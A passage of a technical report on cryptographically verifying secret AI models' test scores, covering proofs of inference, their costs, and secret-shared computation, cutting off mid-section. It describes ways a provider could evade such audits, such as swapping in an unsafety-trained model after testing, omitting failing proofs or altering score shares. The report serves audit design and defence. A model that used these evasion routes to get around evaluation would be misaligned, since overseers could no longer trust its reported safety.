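FlashProve does not check random sampling either. Chat services often choose at random among several likely tokens, so the same question can produce different answers. FlashProve can only confirm that each token was the model's top choice, or apply the looser criterion to a saved reply. To use the strict check, an evaluator would have to turn off the model's randomness during testing, and the results might differ from what users see.

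It is also unclear how much the switch to integers changes Maverick's test scores. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers measured how often the integer version's top-ranked token differs from the original's, but did not run any task benchmarks.

The commitment's limit of 688,127 batches allows about 16.5 million requests in batches of 24, but far fewer if the provider proves them one at a time. One H100 working continuously on full batches would take almost five years to reach the limit. A company with thousands of GPUs could reach it within days and would then have to publish a new commitment.

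### Proving a whole reply with Sable

Sable covers more of each reply than FlashProve does. One proof checks every generated token and the rule for when the model stops, so a provider cannot pass off a shortened reply as complete. It can also check random sampling. The prover must derive its random numbers from a seed fixed in the proof's public statement, so it cannot try different random choices until it gets an answer it wants.

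Solberg tested Sable on Qwen2.5-32B using one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation and server GPU with 96 GB of memory. A text of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds to prove. Four such texts in one proof took 253 seconds, less than four times as long, because they shared the work on the weights. A single text of 16,384 tokens, the same total length, took 398 seconds, which is 57% longer than the four shorter texts because of the extra attention work.

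In these tests the model generated only the last 16 tokens, after a prompt of random tokens. The split between prompt and reply hardly affects the timings, which depend on the total length of the text. Using Wikipedia text for the prompt or random sampling for the reply didn't change the time.

Memory still limits text length. A 32,768-token text did not fit on the GPU, even though Sable holds at most one layer's intermediate values at a time.

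A developer who wants to prove a safety score for a secret model needs a proof system that hides the weights and confirms whole replies. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it confirms only one token per proof. Sable confirms whole replies but is not zero-knowledge. DeepProve is meant to do both, but its repository lists only models smaller than Maverick.

A proof can be slow even if it covers only a sample of the computation. Song's FlashProve-Next took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof of about 8 MB for a model with 0.6 billion weights. Song has not yet finished the argument that this version reveals nothing about the model.

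### Comparing the costs

The table includes systems with a measured or reported time for a whole model. It leaves out NanoZK's projection for GPT-2 and DeepProve's speed-up ratios.

| System and model | Hardware | Text | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 13B | A100 | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | 183 kB (7B model) | 2.4 s (7B model) | — |
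| zkGPT, GPT-2 | 16-core processor | not stated | 21.8 s | — | — | — |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | H100 and 24 processor cores | 24 × 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 18.78 MB per request | 17 s per request | 72–94× |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | 50× |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 362 MB | 40 s | 41× |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | H100 | about 16,000 tokens | about 5 min | — | — | — |

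FlashProve and Sable are the easiest to compare because both prove exact integer versions of large models on recent GPUs. Their developers took the measurements, but the code for both is public, so anyone with the right hardware can repeat them. The figures in the Attestable row are supported only by the company's own claims. The speed is believable, since Sable proves a text of similar length from a model of similar size at 41 tokens per second, but the two proofs may not cover the same things.

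To adjust for model size and text length, Solberg divides the proving time by both:

> cost = proving time / (weights used per token × number of tokens)

This gives 803 / (13 billion × 2,048), or about 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), for zkLLM. FlashProve takes 0.56 picoseconds, and Sable takes between 0.48 and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-32B. FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM by this measure, though newer hardware explains part of the gain.

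杨 reports a much larger speed-up of 5,500 times over earlier methods, but this figure depends heavily on the baseline. If zkLLM had to process all 400 billion of Maverick's weights for every token, taking the same time per weight, FlashProve would be about 1,300 times as fast.

Using fewer weights per token, as mixture-of-experts models do, doesn't necessarily reduce proof time proportionally. Sable also proves Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights for each token. The 4,096-token proof took 84.7 seconds, only 8% less than for Qwen2.5-32B, although each token used about a tenth as many weights. Part of the reason is that using fewer experts per token doesn't reduce the work for attention or for the commitment to the full set of weights.

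### What the overhead figures leave out

Sable's overhead of 41 to 50 and FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 are measured against different baselines. Solberg compares Sable with software that runs the same integer model. Sable's overhead for a 4,096-token text is about 90 when the baseline is an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version of Qwen2.5-32B on widely used serving software.

FlashProve used a tougher baseline from the start. The baseline was vLLM, another popular serving program, running Maverick in an 8-bit format on eight H100s. Adjusted for the number of GPUs, the overhead was about 72 in most conditions and about 94 at the heaviest load, where ordinary serving makes better use of the GPUs.

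The overhead also depends on the balance between reading and writing, because a model takes much longer per token to write a reply than to read a prompt, unless the provider serves many users at once. Song describes FlashProve's baseline as the time needed for reading alone. On the same basis, Sable's overhead for 4,096 tokens would be about 200, because ordinary software reads a text of that length in 0.46 seconds.

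A slow baseline can also make a proof's overhead look small. Sable's overhead for Qwen3-30B-A3B is only 17, mainly because Solberg's serving software generates tokens from that model unusually slowly. The overhead is 41 if only the time for reading the text is counted.

The dollar cost may be more informative to an evaluator than the ratio. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384, assuming a GPU price of $2.50 an hour. At the same price, FlashProve's 9.3 seconds per request would cost less than a cent, but each request normally confirms only one output token. These costs are small for a single answer, and the cost of a whole test depends on the number and length of its answers.

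To prove every reply in a busy commercial service at FlashProve's current overhead, a provider would need 72 to 94 GPUs generating proofs for each GPU that serves customers. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Bing-Jyue Chen, a researcher at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, described how several groups had narrowed this gap over the previous two years, making real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

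## How do proofs of single answers become a proof of a score?

FlashProve and Sable prove what a model produced for particular texts, but a test score depends on hundreds or thousands of answers and a rule for marking them. In 2024, South and colleagues presented the first end-to-end system for proving the test scores of many kinds of model. Its speeds are now out of date, but a developer with a newer prover would follow much the same steps.

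### From a model to a published score

The system is built on the ezkl software and works in five steps:

1. The developer saves the model in a standard file format, and ezkl turns it into a circuit. This produces a large proving key, which the developer needs to make proofs, and a small verification key, which anyone can use to check them.
2. The developer runs the model on the test in the ordinary way and records each question and answer.
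3. It generates a zkSNARK for each question. The proof makes the question, the answer and a hash of the weights public, but keeps the weights secret.
4. It combines the proofs and publishes them with the score.
5. Later, a user who doubts an answer can ask the provider to prove that a model with the same hash produces it.

The circuit calculates the hash from the weights it uses, so a developer can't run one model and attach another model's hash. Step 5 extends this protection to everyday use. South and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions only during official tests. An AI company could similarly publish the safety results of a carefully trained model and then serve a more capable one without safety training.

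The verifier still has to compare the proofs with the full list of questions. Suppose a model refuses 460 of 500 dangerous requests, and the developer leaves out the proofs for 30 of the 40 failures. The remaining proofs are all valid, but the score rises from 92% to 98%.

### What the combined proof reveals

South and colleagues describe three ways to combine the proofs.

| Method | What the verifier sees | Extra work for the developer |
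|---|---|---|
| Bundle the separate proofs | Every answer | Almost none |
| Merge them into one proof | Every answer | A circuit that checks all the proofs |
| Merge them and prove only the score | The score | A circuit that checks all the proofs and marks the answers |

A bundle is the most useful option for an auditor because they can calculate any statistic from the answers, including ones the developer never considered. But a bundle for the safety test would publish the 40 answers in which the model gave dangerous help.

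Merging the proofs gives the verifier a single proof to check, but it doesn't by itself hide the answers. A single proof is useful on a blockchain, where every check costs money. South and colleagues see less reason to merge proofs for an ordinary test score, because the merging circuit can become very large.

Only the last method keeps the answers secret. The developer has to write a new circuit for each type of answer and scoring rule, and someone has to inspect it. If the circuit counted blank answers as refusals, the score would be wrong even though the proof was valid.

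The same method can hide the questions from the public, though not from the developer. A company could publish a hash of a private test and prove that each new model scores higher on it than the last. South and colleagues point out that outsiders learn nothing from a score on an unknown test alone, although the company could also prove facts about the questions.

### What a proof cost in 2024

South and colleagues measured the cost of proving a single output from each of several small models:

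| Model | Weights | Proving time | Checking time | Proving key |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple network for recognising digits | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

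MNIST, the standard test set for handwritten digits, contains 10,000 images. At 0.3 seconds each, proving the first network's answers to all of them would take 50 minutes. For nanoGPT, one output is a single token, so proving a 300-token answer one token at a time would take almost ten days.

The image generator has four times as many weights as nanoGPT, but its proof took about a twentieth of the time. Proving time depends on the number of equations in the circuit, and a transformer like nanoGPT needs more equations per weight because it uses its weights many times in one pass. nanoGPT needed 9.4 million equations and the image generator 2.0 million. The software also rounds the circuit size up to a power of two, which widens the gap by raising these figures to about 16.8 million and 2.1 million.

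Memory limited model size more than time did. The researchers used a machine with a terabyte of memory, and nanoGPT's proving key filled more than a fifth of it. FlashProve now takes about nine seconds to prove a token from a model with 1.6 million times as many weights as nanoGPT, though on a powerful GPU and with requests handled in batches.

### Answer now, prove later

South and colleagues separated running a model from proving its answer, which earlier researchers had treated as one job. In their "predict, then prove" strategy, the provider answers immediately, keeps a record of the input and output, and generates the proof afterwards.

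The developer can run all the test questions through the rounded, integer version of the model and check the score before generating any proofs. Since it already has the full text of each answer, it can also prove many answers at once on different machines.

For a customer, the delay weakens the guarantee. The later proof shows that the provider has a model with the right hash that gives this answer to this question. It doesn't show that the provider used that model for the original answer, since a cheaper model might have given the same one. South and colleagues argue that such a match becomes implausible once the provider has proved enough varied answers.

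FlashProve also generates its proofs after the reply is sent. 孙 (2026) notes in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that a user may receive a malicious reply before the proof exposes it, and that nobody can take back information leaked through a reply.

A customer doesn't need a proof of every answer to deter cheating. If the customer challenges each answer with probability p, and k answers came from a substitute model, then:

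> chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and 300 substituted answers, the chance is about 95%. This assumes that the substitute's answers differ from the real model's and that the provider can't predict which answers the customer will challenge.

To cover the cost of challenges, South and colleagues suggest that the user could pay a fee for each one and receive a reward if the provider fails. If one challenge in 200 exposed a substitution, the reward would have to be 200 times the fee for the user to break even.

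### When the auditor picks the questions last

In the system of South and colleagues, the test is public, so a developer can train a model to do well on it. *zkLLMPoT* addresses this by fixing the order of events:

1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer builds the circuit and commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
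4. The developer proves the committed model's score on those texts, and the auditor accepts it if it falls within the range.

The developer cannot adapt the weights to the questions, because it committed to the weights first. It could still train the model on similar questions if it guesses what kind of test is coming.

zkLLMPoT also avoids generating answers. Its default score is the model's loss, which measures how unlikely the model finds a text that the auditor has supplied:

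> loss = −Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it)

Suppose the text is a dangerous request followed by a refusal of three tokens, and the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss on the refusal is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or 1.02. A model that gave the tokens lower probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 would have a loss of 3.69. One pass over the text gives a model's probabilities for all three tokens, so one proof covers the whole refusal.

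The auditor can reuse the model's circuit to test other properties by changing the scoring rule or the texts. The difference in loss between texts about two groups of people can serve as a measure of fairness. An unusually low loss on a private document suggests that the model memorised it during training.

For a safety test, this method measures something slightly different from a refusal rate. A model might assign a fairly high probability to the auditor's refusal and still write something dangerous, or it might refuse in different words. The auditor would first have to find out which losses correspond to safe behaviour. According to the paper, choosing an acceptable range for a new task requires a separate set of examples.

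Generating a proof for a text of 512 tokens takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. At that rate, a safety test with 500 such texts would take about 18 hours to prove for the largest model. However, the researchers got these times by adding up measurements of separate operations on synthetic numbers, with some times estimated from fitted curves. They did not audit a real model on a real test.

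There seems to be no published proof of a large language model's score on a safety benchmark. zkLLMPoT offers a safety check only as an option, and the published measurements for FlashProve and Sable are for proving texts, not safety scores.

### Proofs about training data and fairness

Some audits check how a developer trained a model, which a test score can't show. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system for such audits. The developer commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask a question about either, such as whether the data includes a particular copyrighted photograph. The developer computes the answer privately and proves that it is correct.

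Proving the training takes the most time. According to *zkLLMPoT*, ZkAudit takes 328 seconds to prove each training step of an image network with 3.5 million weights, so proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 38 days. The proof for each step is only about 9 kilobytes, and the auditor can check it in 6 milliseconds.

Proving privacy during training also takes a long time. Confidential-DPproof certifies that a developer used differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the model. *zkLLMPoT* reports that this takes about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights. The auditor has to stay online throughout and receives no proof to show to others.

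A fairness proof does not have to cover how the model was trained. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lets a company such as a bank give each customer a certificate about the decision on their application. The certificate states that the model would have made the same decision if a protected attribute, such as sex, had been different, even if other details had also changed by up to a stated amount. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the company calculated the certificate correctly from its committed model. The method works for simple, fully connected networks.

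*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) checks whether a model treats whole groups alike, which a fair decision for one customer doesn't show. In normal service, a company answers customers at close to its usual speed, and an auditor later checks a sample of those answers. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of customers, and the method works for networks with tens of millions of weights.

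FairProof certifies a model's behaviour for a range of inputs around one customer, while an ordinary test score covers only the inputs in the test. But both fairness systems apply to models that sort people into categories or give them scores. An equivalent guarantee is much harder to define for a model that writes text, because people have not agreed on how to decide which requests are similar enough to deserve the same answer.

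More recent proposals would use proofs to check compliance with rules on AI. 孙 reports that Anthropic suggests regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider serves only models that have passed a safety review. Regulators could also ask a company to prove that its hardware had been answering users' requests, as part of an agreement to limit the training of stronger models. The proofs would show that the company did this work, but the company could still be training a model on other hardware at the same time.

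### Tests that are harder to prove

Scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, are the easiest to prove because the scoring circuit only has to compare the model's letter with the correct one for each question.

Long answers require evidence about every token. In the system of South and colleagues, each token has its own proof, and the input for each proof must be the question followed by all the tokens already proved. Otherwise, a developer could insert a sentence such as "refuse this request" partway through the answer and prove the model's response to the altered text.

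FlashProve's looser check of whole replies makes it practical to check long answers. According to 孙, the check added no measurable time, and the system checked about 39 reply tokens per second.

**Answers in free text** need a scoring rule that allows for different wording. Some older rules compare the words in an answer with those in a reference answer. If the answer has eight words, the reference has ten, and they share six, then six eighths of the answer is correct and it covers six tenths of the reference. The F1 score combines these two fractions:

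> F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67

Scoring is simple arithmetic, so a circuit can compute it. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a program called zk-nlp-scoring that proves F1 and two similar scores, BLEU and ROUGE, without showing the verifier the model's answers. But a proof of the scoring is useful only if other proofs show that the committed model wrote those answers. Otherwise, a developer could invent good answers and produce a valid proof of their score.

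**Computer code** has to run before anyone can mark it. The coding test HumanEval checks whether a model's programs give the right results. If the developer publishes the programs, the verifier can run them, and only the model's output needs a proof. South and colleagues tried their system on a sample of HumanEval problems with nanoGPT. They describe keeping the programs secret as much harder, because the developer would also have to prove that it ran each one correctly and that the results were right.

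**Another model often acts as judge** in safety tests, because no simple formula can determine whether a reply gives dangerous help. The judge takes the question and the reply as input and outputs a verdict. If the replies and the judge's weights are public, the verifier can run the judge itself, without a proof. If the replies are secret, the developer also has to prove the judge's verdicts and show that the judge received the same replies that the tested model produced. With a judge as large as the tested model, this would roughly double the computation needed for the proof. *VRMaaS* (2026) proposes a verifiable service for reward models, which score replies and could play a similar role.

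**Agents** use tools such as web browsers and code interpreters, so part of the evidence comes from outside the model. A proof can show that the model wrote a certain command after reading a certain web page, but not that the website sent that page. A developer could supply a false page that makes a dangerous task look impossible, and then prove that the model gave up. The verifier would need separate evidence of what each tool returned, which it could get by running the tools itself.

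Agent tests are also long. 孙 gives Anthropic's example of a provider that wants to prove a model spent at least a million tokens searching a piece of software for security flaws and found none. At 39 checked tokens per second, the proofs would take about seven hours on one H100. The provider would also have to split the search into many short attempts to stay within FlashProve's 1,024-token limit, whereas an agent normally keeps a long record of what it has already tried.

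### The cost of a 1,000-question test

Consider a multiple-choice test with 1,000 questions, where each request fills FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens. Pogorelec and 孙 report the rates needed to estimate its cost for Llama 4 Maverick:

| Task | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---:|
| Commit to the weights | Once per model | 39 minutes |
| Generate the proofs | 42 batches × 223 s | 2.6 H100-hours |
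| Send the proofs | 1,000 × 18.78 MB | 19 GB |
| Check the proofs | 1,000 × 17 s | 4.7 hours |

At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, the proofs would cost about $6.50. VerInf, an earlier open-source system, was far slower. 孙 reports that it took 14.3 hours to prove one pass of Maverick over 1,000 tokens on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. A thousand such proofs would take about 20 months and fill 94 terabytes. Part of the gap is due to hardware, because the H100 is much more powerful than the DGX Spark.

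Checking FlashProve's proofs takes 4.7 hours, longer than generating them, if the verifier checks one proof at a time on 24 processor threads. But a single thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so a verifier who gave each thread its own proof might finish in about 15 minutes, if the threads didn't slow each other down by competing for memory.

The proving time of 2.6 hours assumes that the developer proves requests in batches of 24. Proving them one at a time would take about 16 hours at the rate Razzaq gives for single requests.

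The estimate also assumes one scored token per request, as 孙 confirms for FlashProve's main test. It doesn't cover models that write out their reasoning before answering, although many models do better when they do this. The score would be the integer model's score with random sampling turned off.

Finally, the verifier receives 1,000 separate proofs, sees every answer and works out the score. Hiding the answers would require a further proof, which FlashProve's published rates don't cover.

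A safety test with 300-token replies would cost much more than the multiple-choice test if the developer used the strict check on every token. It would need 300,000 proofs, which would take about 775 H100-hours, cost about $1,900 and fill 5.6 terabytes. The looser check could cover each reply in one proof and bring the cost back to that of the multiple-choice test.

Sable can check whole replies strictly. For 1,000 texts of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller model, it would need about 26 GPU-hours, costing $64. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so those proofs would also reveal about 3.6% of the model's encoded weights to the verifier.

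## How does multiparty computation test a secret model on secret questions?

A proof of inference hides the model's weights but not the evaluator's questions, because the developer has to run the model on them. Some evaluators can't accept this. For example, the consortium MLCommons has a safety benchmark, AILuminate, with a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed, according to Trask and colleagues. The prompts cover subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

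With secure multiparty computation (MPC), the developer enters the weights, the institute enters the questions, and neither sees the other's input. The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) calls this "oblivious model inference". In the most common approach, the two sides split every number into random-looking pieces and run the model on the pieces.

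### Splitting a number into shares

Suppose one of the developer's weights is 7 and one of the institute's inputs is 5. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 100. The developer picks a random number, 48, sends it to the institute and keeps 60. These two shares add up to 108, which is 7 modulo 101. The institute splits 5 in the same way, sending 22 to the developer and keeping 84.

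The institute learns nothing from the 48, because the developer was equally likely to send that number whatever the weight was. If the weight had been 8, the developer would have kept 61 instead of 60.

To add the two secrets, each side adds the shares it holds, without sending any messages. The developer gets 60 + 22 = 82, and the institute gets 48 + 84 = 132, which is 31 modulo 101. These are valid shares of the answer, since 82 + 31 = 113, which is 12 modulo 101. Multiplying a secret by a number that both sides know also takes no messages, because each side multiplies its own share.

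### Multiplying two secrets

Multiplying the weight by the input is harder. The product (60 + 48) × (22 + 84) includes the terms 60 × 84 and 48 × 22, and neither side holds both numbers in either term. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026), who built a system for screening secret drug candidates, describe the standard solution in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*. Before the computation starts, somebody picks two random numbers, a and b, and computes their product, c. These three numbers are called a Beaver triple, and each side receives a share of each number. In this example, the triple is 3, 4 and 12.

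| Value | Developer's share | Institute's share | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight w | 60 | 48 | 7 |
| Input x | 22 | 84 | 5 |
| a | 90 | 14 | 3 |
| b | 35 | 70 | 4 |
| c = ab | 51 | 62 | 12 |

1. Each side subtracts its share of a from its share of the weight. The developer gets 71 and the institute gets 34. They exchange these numbers and add them, which gives d = 7 − 3 = 4.
2. They do the same with the input and b. The developer gets 88 and the institute gets 14, so e = 5 − 4 = 1.
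3. Since w = a + d and x = b + e, the product is:

> wx = c + d·b + e·a + d·e = 12 + 4·4 + 1·3 + 4·1 = 35

4. Each side calculates this formula with its own shares, and only the developer adds the last term. The developer gets 51 + 4·35 + 1·90 + 4 = 285, or 83. The institute gets 62 + 4·70 + 1·14 = 356, or 53. The two results add up to 136, which is 35 modulo 101.

The developer knows the weight is 7, so it can work out that a was 3. But it doesn't know b, so the 1 it sees in step 2 could have come from any input. The institute can similarly work out b but not a. Neither side sees the 35, because each keeps its share for the next step of the model.

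The sides need fresh random numbers for every secret they mask. If two secrets had the same mask, the difference between the opened values would equal the difference between the secrets (Ma, Li and Schmid, *FuseFSS*, 2026).

### From one product to a whole test

The same method works for whole matrices, with random matrices in place of a, b and c. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion ordinary multiplications, but each side sends only 2 million masked numbers. Matrix products therefore need relatively little communication, even though they make up most of a language model's arithmetic.

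Real systems usually work modulo 2⁶⁴ because 64-bit processors do this automatically. Pentyala and colleagues store fractions as multiples of 1/65,536, and this rounding changed their model's predictions by 0.015% on average. As with zero-knowledge proofs, the score is for a slightly rounded version of the model.

The institute also has to hide which tokens its questions contain. A model normally starts by looking up each token's row in a table of weights, but the position of that row would reveal the token. The institute can instead enter each token as a list of zeros with a single 1. Multiplying this list by the table selects the right row without revealing its position.

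The two sides can also score the answers on shares. In a multiple-choice test, they jointly compare the model's letter with the correct one, add up the matches and reveal only the total. In a test with written answers, every token of the reply stays in shares and feeds into the next pass. If another AI model grades the answers, it also has to run on shares.

Both sides need to know the sequence of operations, so the institute still learns the model's architecture. The developer learns how long the questions are, unless the institute pads them all to the same length.

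### Why comparisons take most of the communication

In MPC, no party knows the intermediate values, so the parties have to compute even comparisons and exponentials together. The prover in a zero-knowledge proof knows all of these values and only has to prove that they are correct.

Even checking whether a number is negative takes several messages. Suppose the numbers from 51 to 100 stand for −50 to −1, and the developer holds the share 60. If the institute holds 48, the sum is 108, which wraps around at 101 to give 7. If it holds 34, the sum is 94, which stands for −7. The developer therefore can't tell from its own share whether the secret is negative. Activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, depend on this check.

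One solution is to convert the shares into shares of individual binary digits and then add them with carrying, as in school arithmetic. Each carry depends on the one before, so the simplest version takes about 64 rounds of messages for a 64-bit number.

Garbled circuits need only a few rounds, however long the calculation is. The two sides write the function as a circuit of simple gates, such as AND, that work on 0s and 1s. One side assigns two random keys to every wire, one for each possible value. For each gate, it makes a table of the four possible outputs and encrypts each one with the matching pair of input keys. The other side holds one key for each input wire, so it can open only one entry, which contains the key for the output wire. It never learns whether a key stands for 0 or 1. It gets the keys for its own inputs through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the receiver picks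 one of two items without the sender finding out which. The drawback is that the first side has to send an encrypted table for every gate.

Function secret sharing moves most of the work to before the test. Suppose the two sides hold shares of 7 and want to know whether it is negative:

1. A dealer picks a random mask, say 30, and gives each side a share of it.
2. The dealer writes a table with an entry for each number from 0 to 100. The entry is 1 if subtracting 30 from that number gives a negative result, and 0 otherwise.
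3. The dealer splits every entry into two shares, which produces two random-looking tables, and gives one to each side.
4. The two sides add the mask to their secret and open the result, 37. Each reads entry 37 in its own table. If they find 58 and 43, the sum is 101, or 0, so the secret is not negative.

In practice the two sides keep these results as shares. A full table for 64-bit numbers would be too large to store, so systems compress each table into a key of roughly a kilobyte. Each key works only once, and a model needs many of them. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 17.1 GB for one query to BERT-Base, an older language model with 110 million weights.

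The keys greatly reduce the number of messages during the test itself. Pentyala and colleagues calculated how much communication their drug model, which has 0.8 million weights, would require if the weights and all the inputs were secret. One prediction would require about 435,000 comparisons. With binary digits, each server would send 481 MB over 1,727 rounds, and with function secret sharing it would send 41.5 MB over 90 rounds. If a message takes 35 milliseconds to arrive, 1,727 rounds take at least a minute. However, in a test with 500 questions, the servers can process many questions in the same rounds.

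Softmax is especially demanding because it involves finding the largest score, calculating exponentials and dividing. *MPCFormer* (2022) reports that softmax took 50.3 GB of communication in one run of BERT-Base, and the activation function GeLU took another 14.8 GB. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) estimates that such operations account for 75% to 90% of all communication.

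### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, needs far fewer messages but much more computation. *PrivDNN* (2026) describes two ways to use it. The institute could encrypt its questions and have the developer run the model on them, or the developer could encrypt the model and have the institute run it. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) explains that every operation adds noise to the encrypted numbers, so the computer must regularly remove it with a computationally intensive procedure called bootstrapping. The encryption studied in that paper supports only addition and multiplication, so the computer has to approximate functions such as ReLU with polynomials. Encrypted numbers can also take up thousands of times as much memory as ordinary ones. Many systems therefore use homomorphic encryption for matrix products and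 switch to MPC for the other functions, as *CryptoGen* (2026) describes.

### Two parties or a helper

The simplest arrangement involves only the developer and the institute. Neither has to trust an outsider, but they have to produce the random triples themselves, using oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption. They can also generate keys for function secret sharing without a dealer, though Xue and colleagues note that this takes a round of messages for each level of the key.

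A helper can greatly reduce the work of preparation by acting as the dealer. It never sees the weights or the questions, and it can finish its work before the test starts. But it must not leak information to either side. In the multiplication example, if the helper told the developer that b was 4, the developer could add the 1 from step 2 and learn that the institute's input was 5.

Other protocols use three servers and rely on an honest majority, meaning that no two servers collude. For example, the parties can split each secret into three pieces and give each server a different two. Each server is missing one piece, but any two servers can reconstruct the secret together. Multiplication becomes easier because, for any two pieces, at least one server holds both. Huang and colleagues warn that it is hard to guarantee that servers won't collude if they are in the same building or one company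 controls them.

Rival states would have to find a third party that both accept. A similar problem arose in an auction of Danish sugar beet contracts. ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas* explains that farmers didn't want to reveal their bids to Danisco, the company that bought their beets, while Danisco wouldn't let the farmers' association run the auction alone. Hiring an outside consultancy would have been very expensive, so Danisco, the association and a university research project each ran one server.

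Two states could similarly run one server each and ask a neutral country's research institute or an international agency to run the third. The stakes would be much higher than in the auction, because a third party that secretly worked with one state could expose the other's weights. A dealer might be easier to accept than a third server, since it could erase its records before either state entered any data. If the states couldn't agree on anyone, they could use a slower two-party protocol.

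### Parties who break the rules

Most published systems for running neural networks under MPC offer only semi-honest security, meaning they protect the inputs from parties who follow the protocol but try to learn more from the messages they receive. Evans and colleagues consider this threat model realistic when the parties trust each other to act honestly but worry that someone might later break into their stored data.

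Secret sharing alone does not stop a developer from cheating. Suppose a model refuses 460 of 500 dangerous requests, and the developer and the institute hold shares that add up to 460. The developer can add 40 to its share before the two are combined, and the institute will see a score of 500.

Malicious security protects against parties who break the protocol. One method gives every secret x a tag, k·x, where k is a random key that neither side knows. The two sides hold shares of both x and its tag. To add 40 to the score undetected, the developer must also add 40k to the tag, but it can only guess k. Xue and colleagues propose a design in which every value has three such tags, and the chance that cheating goes undetected is about 2⁻¹⁴⁸. The design relies on a trusted chip in each server. They estimate that a version with an outside dealer would need 37.6 GB of prepared data for each BERT-Base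 query, about twice as much as the semi-honest version.

The tags also help protect secrecy. Without them, a party could alter a hidden value and learn something about it from whether the computation failed.

Even a maliciously secure protocol doesn't check that the inputs are truthful. Comparing the model's weights with an earlier commitment can check them, but this adds computation. *PrivaDE* (2025) instead uses a zero-knowledge proof to verify the model's run on a small representative part of a private dataset, then a maliciously secure multiparty protocol to calculate the score. This reveals some information about the inputs, and how much depends mainly on the sample size.

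*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* proposes a check that takes less computation, for models with public weights. The user hides three extra tokens at random positions in the question and compares the model's output for them with known correct values. The company running the model can't tell which tokens are the check. In tests on two small models, a single step of further training changed these outputs by at least 471 in total, while ordinary rounding differences changed them by at most 11. For a secret model, someone would first have to establish the correct values, for example with a zero-knowledge proof.

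### Who sees the score, and what it reveals

In any two-party protocol, one side learns the result first. Evans and colleagues explain that this side, if malicious, can then refuse to send the last message, so most protocols promise only "security with abort", which allows this. A developer that saw a bad score first could end the test and blame a network fault, much as the host of a warhead inspection could withhold a bad result by calling it an "error". The two sides can avoid this by agreeing that the institute receives the score first.

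Repeated results can reveal more than a single score does. If the institute runs a 500-question test and then runs it again without one question, the difference between the two totals shows how the model scored on that question. A developer could also learn about the questions by entering a model that refuses only requests about explosives. The number of refusals would show how many such requests the test contains.

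A total score between 0 and 500 carries at most about 9 bits of information, so a few scores reveal very little about billions of weights. Full answers reveal much more. If a model only multiplied each input by a weight and added the results, the institute could enter a 1 followed by zeros and read off the first weight. Large models' weights are harder to extract, but *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites research in which attackers extracted weights and training data from deployed models. *EncFormer* (2026) notes that access to a model can be enough to extract private information.

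Commitments can prevent both tricks that use repeated tests. A developer that has committed to its weights can't swap in a model designed to probe the questions, and an institute that has committed to its questions can't remove them one at a time. The two sides could also agree to reveal only whether the model passed, which would reduce each result from 9 bits to one.

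## What has multiparty computation been used to audit, and how slow is it?

Researchers have used MPC to check small models for discrimination, to run benchmarks on language models and to investigate individual predictions. The discrimination checks took less than a second each. A language model with 7 billion weights takes at least 12 seconds to produce one token under MPC, even on fast GPUs.

### A fairness check on data that stays secret

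A regulator who wants to know whether a bank's lending model disadvantages an ethnic group needs to know the applicants' ethnicity. Applicants may not want to disclose it, and privacy law may restrict the bank from collecting it. The bank also wants to keep its model secret. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, designed a protocol for this situation:

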